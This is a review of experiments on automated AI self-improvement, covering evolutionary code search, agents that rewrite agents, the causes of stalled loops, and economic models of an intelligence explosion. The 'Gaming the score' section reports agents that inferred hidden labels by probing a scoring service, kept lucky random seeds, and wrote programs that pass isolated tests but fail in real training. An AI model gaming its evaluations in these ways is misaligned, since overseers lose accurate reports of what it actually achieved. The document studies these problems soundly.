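Some improvements to AI can be tested exactly and with little compute. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's main language model. The evaluator timed each candidate on a real chip, so no candidate needed a training run. The new program made this operation 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Another search improved how Google assigns jobs to its machines, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

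Small percentage savings are worth most to large developers, since 1 per cent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, while 1 per cent of a $10,000 run is $100. Smaller developers may have more room for improvement, because fewer engineers have worked on their code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

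AlphaEvolve has completed one step of recursive self-improvement, since Gemini models helped speed up Gemini's own training. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing its AI chips, but a 1 per cent saving in training time doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding savings.

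Changes to a model's design or training method are harder to test. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searched for improvements in three parts of AI development. Its system starts with notes from research papers and uses a separate step to analyse each experiment and record the lessons. The table compares these searches with ShinkaEvolve's search for a load-balancing loss, which stops a mixture-of-experts model from sending too many tokens to the same few experts.

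| Search | One evaluation | Search length | Result in a larger test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShinkaEvolve: load-balancing loss | Train a model with 82 million active parameters on 2.1 billion tokens | 30 evaluations | Consistently better than a standard loss in a 2.7-billion-parameter model |
| ASI-Evolve: attention design | Train a 20-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 1,773 rounds, 1,350 candidates | Average score of 52.0, against 51.0 for DeltaNet, the starting design |
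| ASI-Evolve: data cleaning | Clean 500 documents and have a language model grade 50 of them | Not published | Average score of 44.1, against 40.2 with the uncleaned data |
| ASI-Evolve: reinforcement learning | Train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps | 300 rounds | 31.7% on a mathematics contest, against 20% for GRPO, a standard method |

ShinkaEvolve's new loss is encouraging because it took only 30 training runs to find. Each run took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the whole search took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But the search started from a widely used loss and added one term, which is a much smaller job than inventing a new design. Checking the result also took more compute than finding it, since one training run of the larger model took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than twice as much as the whole search.

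ASI-Evolve, which solved circle packing in 17 rounds, ran for 1,773 rounds on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. The attention search had no fixed target at which to stop, so the round counts are only a rough guide to relative difficulty. Its best design raised the average score by only about one point. The team reports single scores without error bars, and scores on one test of yes-or-no questions ranged from 54 to 63 per cent among the designs. That range alone could move the average by more than half a point.

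The new attention designs may also run more slowly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't write the low-level code that makes a design fast, so a design that scores better after the same number of tokens may not score better for the same compute.

The data-cleaning experiment used a language model to grade the cleaned documents, so no model had to be trained during the search. In the final test, the average score rose by about four points, and the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, rose from 27 to 46 per cent. Since 27 per cent is barely better than guessing, part of the rise may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Even so, a search using a grader that needed little compute found a change that helped a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

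### Evolving the model's parameters

Evolution strategies apply the same general idea to a model's parameters instead of its code. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune models that other companies had trained:

1. Make 30 versions of the model by adding small random numbers to all its parameters.
2. Have each version answer the training questions, and score the answers.
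3. Give each version a weight, positive if it scored above average and negative if it scored below.
4. Multiply each version's random changes by its weight, average the results, and move the original model a small distance in that direction.

It was surprising that a population of 30 could be enough, because earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for models thousands of times smaller. In tests of seven models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven. A 3-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 10 per cent accuracy to 60.5 per cent with evolution strategies, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best reinforcement-learning result.

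The method clearly saves memory, because it doesn't calculate how each parameter affected the answer. Running a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes for the parameters, whereas ordinary training typically needs over 100. A university could therefore adapt a model on chips that can run it but can't train it in the usual way. The saving in compute is less certain, since both methods have to generate and score many answers.

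*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested the method on more datasets and found that models lose existing abilities. It also notes that most of Qiu and colleagues' study used a single dataset and didn't thoroughly check for such losses. If a developer has to retrain the lost abilities, some of the saving disappears.

### Do low evaluation counts carry over to new models?

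This table shows what 150 evaluations would cost for four kinds of test, assuming an H100 that costs $3 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its top speed:

| One evaluation | Training compute | Cost of one | Cost of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a circle-packing program | None | 1 cent | $1.25 |
| Train ShinkaEvolve's small model | 10¹⁸ FLOP | $2 | $330 |
| Train ASI-Evolve's final test model | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $1,600 | $250,000 |
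| Train Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | $1.2 million | $190 million |

Real costs can be much higher because small experimental models use chips inefficiently. By this calculation, one of ASI-Evolve's 20-million-parameter models should train in five minutes, but the team says each evaluation took hours. Evaluating 1,350 candidates at three hours each would cost about $12,000.

Training results are also noisy, whereas a circle-packing program gets an exact score. Suppose one design is truly half a point better than another, but repeated runs of the same design typically vary by half a point. A researcher would need about eight runs of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Testing 150 designs eight times each would take 1,200 runs.

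A search that ignores noise in its scores tends to select candidates that scored well by luck. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better scaffold for solving contest mathematics, testing each candidate three times on 30 problems. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winning scaffold ten times, its score fell, and the scaffold did no better than one found by repeatedly asking a model for scaffolds. Both did worse than taking the most common of several answers.

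The usual way to save compute is to test candidates on small models and train large models only for the best candidates. This worked fairly well for ASI-Evolve. Its final test runs used about 6,500 times as much compute as its first tests, and four of the five designs the team chose for them still beat Mamba2, a strong human design. The fifth nearly matched DeltaNet. A small laboratory can therefore do useful searches for improvements that help at every scale.

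Small tests are much less likely to find improvements whose benefit grows with scale, such as the Chinchilla rule. ASI-Evolve's first tests used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at that scale the rule would have made so little difference that the search would probably have discarded it. A developer with a small cluster may have to wait for someone else to publish such a method.

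## Experiments with agents that improve agents

A search can improve a program that is itself an AI agent, and the improved agent might then run the next search better. Researchers have built loops that change the agent's scaffold, the agent's own weights (its parameters), or the code that trains another model, usually a small one. Testing a change to training code requires a training run, though it may last only a few minutes.

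*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) counts all of these as self-improvement if they lead to a better successor. *AREX-2* (Liu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to an agent that keeps refining its solution to one problem, which doesn't by itself make the agent better at the next. In all the loops described here, people still choose the starting agent, the goal and the rules of the search.

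### Rewriting the scaffold

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and makes one new agent in each of 80 rounds:

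1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature that might have helped.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

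The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout each run, so the improvement came from the scaffold. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists some of the changes, such as viewing only the relevant lines of a file and writing several fixes before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a bare agent, which left plenty of room for such improvements.

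The gains partly carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot-evolved agent showed only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task by writing and testing programs until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's average grade beats the best so far. The research agent sees scores while it works, but its grade comes from data it never sees.

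In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. Weco then tried the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
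| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile) | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, % improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent, but the comparison with Weco's own agent, the product of two years of human work, is less impressive than it sounds. Those two agents were close on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The final agent had a clear lead on the programming contests, but Weco's agent was no better than the starting agent there. The weather result comes from three attempts at a single task.

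Much of the improvement probably came from using fewer tokens. The starting agent put the full history of its work into its main prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, and on two of the benchmarks its prompts were typically about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. The same money therefore buys more attempts. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports a similar saving from another automated search, which cut the cost of running coding agents by about a third with little change in performance. Changes like these don't require training a model, so a small developer can copy them easily.

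The evolved code also contains parts that do nothing. One rule in the final agent is supposed to stop it from choosing a program that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the benchmark runs, the rule had never changed a choice. They don't know which of the other parts matter.

### Small models

Most of these loops rely on large models. In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues at Amazon tested whether smaller models could improve themselves. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 and Haiku 4.5 with a method that rewrites only the prompt. They also tested Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, with a method that rewrites the agent's code.

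| Model | Test with the largest gain | Before | After | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mathematics in ten languages | 67% | 77% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Academic knowledge | 77.1% | 79.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mathematics in ten languages | 93% | 94.2% | 1.3% |

The 15.5 per cent gain also slightly overstates the typical result. Three independent runs averaged 74.75 per cent, a relative gain of about 12 per cent.

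That optimisation took only 97,000 tokens and cost 4 cents. But it lengthened the prompt from 13 words to 467, and the model has to read the prompt for every question. At the same prices, the extra reading costs more than the optimisation after about 300 questions, unless the operator stores the processed prompt for reuse.

The Qwen3-4B experiment is the more useful test of independence because the model rewrote the agent without help from a larger one. It ran on eight A10G GPUs, which are much less powerful than the chips in frontier data centres. Small models tended to stop early, so the researchers had to instruct the model never to conclude that the agent needed no more improvements. The experiment shows that a complete scaffold-improvement loop can run on modest hardware, but the gains were less than three percentage points.

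### Searching for better training code

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, gives a coding agent the program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. After about 700 attempts, it had kept about 20 edits. Together they made training a model to match GPT-2 about 11 per cent faster, and Karpathy reported that they worked in a model twice as deep as the one the agent had trained.

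At five minutes each, 700 attempts take 58 hours. At $3 an hour, the chips cost about $175, not including the cost of the coding agent. If the run to match GPT-2 costs $60, the improvement saves about $7 per run, which covers the cost of the chips after about 25 runs. If the same percentage saving held for a run costing $1,600 or more, one run would cover it.

Autoresearch needs little compute, but it completes only half of a recursive loop. Its coding agent improves a model of GPT-2's generation, which can't do research itself, and the agent stays the same throughout.

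Anthropic gave its agents a more open problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face in supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

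Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student would score 80 per cent if it learned from correct labels. A student that scores 70 per cent has recovered half of the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. People still helped by giving each agent a different research direction to start from. The agents did much better this way, because otherwise they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

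The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Another leading method gained half a point, which could have been chance, when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. All the searches had used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so this is another case in which small experiments were a poor guide to large ones.

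### Training the agent itself

*Frontis-MA1* describes an open system that changes both the scaffold and the weights. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to draft, improve, debug and combine machine-learning programs. The agent then uses the same operations in an evolutionary search. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past machine-learning contests, the training raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39 to 61 per cent. A more elaborate search with some general advice built in reached 71 per cent.

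The agent had 12 hours for each contest on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and could use only 12 gigabytes of the card's memory. The card almost certainly ran the programs that the model wrote, while the model itself ran on something larger. A 35-billion-parameter model takes up 17.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

The test budget also excludes the model's training. One attempt at all 22 contests takes at most 264 hours on the gaming card. Reinforcement learning also requires running the programs the model writes. If the model practised on, hypothetically, 10,000 programs that took ten minutes each, those runs alone would take about 1,700 hours. Updating the parameters takes further compute, as did training the original 35-billion-parameter model.

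*Frontis-MA1* also reports results on NatureBench Lite, which the team kept out of training. With the new search method, the system matched the best published result on 50 per cent of tasks, up from 20 per cent. Adding the newly trained model raised this to 70 per cent. The new weights helped on unfamiliar tasks, but less than the search method did. This was only one round of training, so we can't tell whether the trained model would be better at producing its own successor.

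Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, ran more than one round of self-improvement. In each round, Qwen3.6-27B designed teams of agents, all copies of itself with different roles, and judged how well each team worked. The system then trained the model on records of its own work. After two rounds, performance per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four open-ended benchmarks. A model can raise that ratio by doing better work or by writing less, and two rounds are too few to show a trend.

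### Why the loops stall

A loop can only find improvements that its evaluator detects. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, found that long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled once all the candidates looked about equally good. In the Amazon study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was already near this limit, since it got 93 per cent of the mathematics questions right before the search began.

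Chance variation in scores misleads the loop even when an agent has plenty of room to improve. Suppose 99 rewrites make no real difference to an agent, and chance typically moves a score by 0.01. The best of the 99 will usually look about 0.025 better than the original. If the loop accepts it, every later candidate has to beat a score inflated by chance.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured how much damage unreliable scores do. Their agents, built at Meta, compete in machine-learning contests. In earlier systems of this kind, each agent split the data and reported its own score. An easy split or a bug in the scoring code could make a bad program look like the best one, and the search would then build on it.

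To fix this, the team took scoring away from the agents. They divided the data once, with 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for guiding the search and 10 per cent for choosing the final program. A separate process scored every program, and the agents saw the scores but not the correct answers.

| Average position in the contests (percentile) | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
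| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate, fixed scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a slightly lower gain in their discussion, 13 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. By either set of figures, two extra days of compute helped only when the scores were reliable.

Researchers had blamed the earlier stalls on overfitting to the validation data, which guides the search. The Meta team tested this by using that data, instead of the untouched 10 per cent, to choose the final program. If the programs had overfitted, this should have led to a worse choice, but it made almost no difference. Most of the problem in these runs was therefore noise. The team acknowledges that a much longer search might still overfit.

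### Gaming the score

Agents also find ways to raise a score without doing the intended work. Anthropic's agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, but couldn't see the correct labels. Some worked out labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. Others trained the same model with many random starting values, kept the luckiest result and built on it. On the programming data, agents ran the code to check whether it was correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

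Wen and colleagues predicted none of this, and when they fixed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit, but unlimited submissions made its test set part of the search. The 0.97 result is therefore probably higher than the method would achieve on fresh data of the same kind.

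AIDE² produced a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small GPU programs, a kind of task that the search hadn't used. They counted a case as gaming if a program ran faster in an isolated test but crashed, or kept less than half of the speedup, in a real training run. The gaming rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for Weco's own agent. There were only 38 cases, so the gap between the final agent and Weco's own is about three programs. The measure also can't distinguish cheating from honest work that happened to suit the isolated test better than real training.

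The final agent also repaired a broken scoring script in which one failed test case made all the others crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. But the repair could also raise the agent's own grade, so it is weak evidence of honesty. It also shows that a rewrite could affect part of the scoring process, which a loop's designers should normally prevent.

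### Letting the evaluator improve

Loops have generally made the most progress where something strict, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, judges the results. They have made less where a model judges its own work. Iacob and colleagues designed the Red Queen Gödel Machine for tasks that have no strict test. It evolves the evaluators along with the agents. When the task is writing scientific papers, for example, it works like this:

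1. The system fixes one AI reviewer and uses it to score papers from many versions of the writing agent.
2. At a checkpoint, it tests rival reviewers on a fixed set of real examples with known answers.
3. It replaces the reviewer only if a rival is better by more than chance would explain.
4. It deletes every score the old reviewer gave, and the new reviewer begins scoring the agents again.

The system deletes the scores because when the team kept them, a new reviewer hardly changed the ranking. Deleting them can mean repeating many evaluations, so the system limits the repeats by doubling the gap between checkpoints each time. If each replacement meant repeating all earlier evaluations, a run of 1,000 evaluations would require about 500,000 repeats if the reviewer were replaced after every one, compared with about 1,000 with doubling gaps.

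A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers from one writer produced by the Red Queen search, compared with 21.8 per cent for a writer from a search that had a fixed evaluator and used almost the same number of tokens. Using five times as many tokens raised the rate only to 40.5 per cent. The result doesn't show that scientists would prefer the papers, because one of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search and AI reviewers can miss the same flaws.

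The gains were smaller on mathematical proofs, where the graders are harder to fool. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system. However, 55 per cent of the hand-designed system's proofs were perfect, compared with 48.3 per cent of the agent's.

The method also saved compute in programming, where a good test already existed. Running the tests takes many steps, while asking an AI reviewer takes a single query. Using both the tests and the reviewer, the search reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

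The evaluator can't improve without limit, because the system still judges it against a fixed set of correct answers. Iacob and colleagues think the set should eventually serve only as a safeguard, with other goals added, but their searches have been too short to test how far the evaluator could improve that way.

### Whose models do the work?

| Experiment | Models in the loop | Cost or hardware |
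| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About $22,000 for a SWE-bench run |
| AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7 writes the changes, Gemini 3 Flash does the tasks | Total not given |
| Amazon, prompt only | Claude Haiku 3 | 4 cents |
| Amazon, agent's code | Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | 8 A10G GPUs |
| Anthropic's researchers | Claude Opus 4.6 | $18,000 |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8 H200 GPUs for up to 72 hours per contest |
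| Red Queen, paper reviewing | GPT-5.5 writes the changes, Nemotron 3 Ultra (open-weight) does the reviewing | A thirteenth of the token cost with GPT-5.5 alone |

Except for Qwen3-4B and Nemotron, these are commercial models that most users can only rent. A university could afford any of the runs with a known cost, but it would depend on a frontier developer's prices and permission. Autoresearch normally does too, because it works through a coding agent such as Claude or Codex.

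Renting a model also brings improvements that come from the provider's training compute rather than from the self-improvement loop. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced Google's Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 and left the scaffold unchanged, the 24-hour result rose from the 72nd percentile to the 82nd.

A good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. In Weco's tests on programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash with the final AIDE² scaffold scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting scaffold scored 1,796. Each run had a $20 budget, which favours the cheaper model because it can make more attempts. On the machine-learning contests, Fable 5 remained the strongest model, and the final scaffold hardly helped it.

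The Red Queen experiment suggests that renting a frontier model only for the small amount of work that needs it could also reduce the dependence. Performance stayed close to that of GPT-5.5 alone. The team has tried this only on reviewing papers, and Nic Lane, one of the researchers, calls it "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*.

### Does a better agent make a better improver?

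In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent rewrites its own code, so an improvement in its programming ability could also improve the next rewrite. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent did all the rewriting. According to results collected by Li and colleagues, this version scored 39 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 50 per cent for the full system, and 28 per cent on 50 Polyglot tasks, compared with 38 per cent. Only 32.5 per cent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system.

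This is the best evidence in these experiments that improved agents are better at improving agents. It is still limited, because a search can do well or badly by luck, and the Polyglot difference is only five tasks.

AIDE² didn't have this kind of feedback in its main run, because Weco's human-designed agent wrote all seven accepted rewrites of the research agent. The company therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which an agent from the middle of the run took over the outer loop. Three runs with the evolved agent in charge ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-designed agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

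According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system has reached the first level of Weco's own scale, "net positive", but not the second, "ignition", at which an improved agent becomes better at improving agents. Qingsong Wen (2026) similarly concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that some systems in the wider field have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that none has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

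Detecting ignition may take more compute than running the loop. The six runs of Weco's test went through 300 steps, three times as many as the main run, and the results were still inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues say that a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive. A university with a similar budget might therefore build a loop that improves itself but be unable to confirm it.

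## Economic models of self-sustaining improvement

Weco couldn't afford to test whether its improved agent was also a better improver. Economists have studied the same question for whole companies by comparing how fast AI methods improve with how fast the effort to improve them grows.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research as a loop:

1. Better methods make a model more capable for the same training compute.
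2. More capable models get more research done.
3. More research finds better methods.

Ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop speeds up progress only if its steps are strong enough to overcome this. Economists measure the strength of a step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. With training compute and staff held constant, progress keeps speeding up only if:

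return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to methods > 1

The first term, the return to research, is how much methods improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1 per cent. It already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The second term is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable models become when methods improve.

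Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI researchers. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, which makes the third elasticity 6.5. They assume that a tenfold improvement in methods would also add about 15 points.

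The product therefore exceeds one if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to reach that threshold.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold rise is about 9 per cent per point, and the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

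A product of 0.59 still means that AI speeds up research considerably. If people improve the methods by 1 per cent, the loop adds a further 0.59 per cent, then 0.35 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. But each addition is smaller than the last, so fast progress depends on a growing supply of people or chips.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast methods improve, and the choice between them changes the result. This table repeats the calculation for each one, with research effort still tripling every year and AI still adding 9 per cent per point:

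| Yearly improvement in methods | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.22 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3× (the rate used above) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5× (all of AI development) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10× (all of AI development, higher estimate) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.23 |

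With the highest estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Ho, the loop would already be accelerating by itself.

The first row uses the slower progress that Gundlach's team found in small training runs. It is only an illustration, because it uses the frontier growth rate for research effort, and a developer on a fixed budget would increase its effort more slowly. If its effort grew 1.5-fold a year, the return would be 1 again and the threshold would go back to 15 per cent. But such a developer gets many of its methods from other people's publications, so its own effort would not explain all of its progress.

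The 9 per cent figure is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think staff probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the figure too high. But it is an average over a period when each new model seems to have helped more than the last, so the current figure could be higher.

They also suggest estimating it as the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number that reflects how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Earlier research puts that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what the companies spend.

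### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Making people four times as productive doesn't necessarily quadruple research effort, because research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. In a standard economic formula that gives labour a one-third weight, quadrupling labour while compute stays constant raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. This increase works out to about 3 per cent per ECI point, and the product falls to 0.19.

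Frontier developers buy a lot of experimental compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending went to work other than final training runs. The estimate relies on financial documents from before the end of that year and on a wide range for the largest run, GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It shows that OpenAI thought this work was worth paying for, but not how much progress the company could make with far more researchers and the same chips.

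Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other by looking at how companies respond to price changes. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute will use much more compute per researcher, while one that needs them in fixed proportions won't change the mix. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits research, however many AI researchers are added.

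They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means a company would use six times as much compute per researcher if relative wages doubled. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

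The answers differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If the second answer is right, an explosion on fixed compute is possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But then people could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data aren't enough to determine which version is correct. The companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The one-third ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that spending on other R&D compute that year was about nine times the spending on final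 runs.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already set out several ways round a shortage of compute:

- Better methods make each experiment cheaper, so the same cluster can run more of them.
- Researchers can predict large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
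- AI researchers with plenty of time can find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
- They can work on scaffolds and prompts, which need little or no training.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed.

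That is a good argument against treating the number of large experiments as a strict limit. The other replies are weaker if the most valuable methods work only at large scale. Eth and Davidson accept that past researchers may have found easy improvements each time compute grew, and that these would run out on fixed hardware.

They estimate the return to research by counting how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning. For AI software as a whole they guess 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant. At a return of 3, each doubling of efficiency takes 63 per cent as long as the last, while at 0.7 it takes 35 per cent longer.

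They start from a future AI that can do all AI research, so better software directly means more researchers. This makes their condition easier to meet than that of Cunningham and colleagues. If such an AI exists, they put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware at 30 to 60 per cent.

Forethought also calculates how much an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up progress on fixed compute. If compute and researchers were as hard to substitute for each other as capital and labour are in US manufacturing, the maximum speed-up would be about sixfold. Under the economic estimate that implies the weakest bottleneck, it would be about a hundredfold. But those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and none measures the effect of smarter workers. The research note gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply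 effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year.

Newer models haven't resolved the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes in more detail how AI takes over research tasks from people, but leaves out both kinds of compute bottleneck.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its products and tools. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its value. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

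Claude has improved fastest at tasks with a clear score. In one test, it speeds up the code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

Large gains of this kind don't necessarily make AI development much faster overall. If two parts of a training run each use half the compute, reducing one part's compute to almost nothing only roughly doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts". They also cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, much sooner than it does for people.

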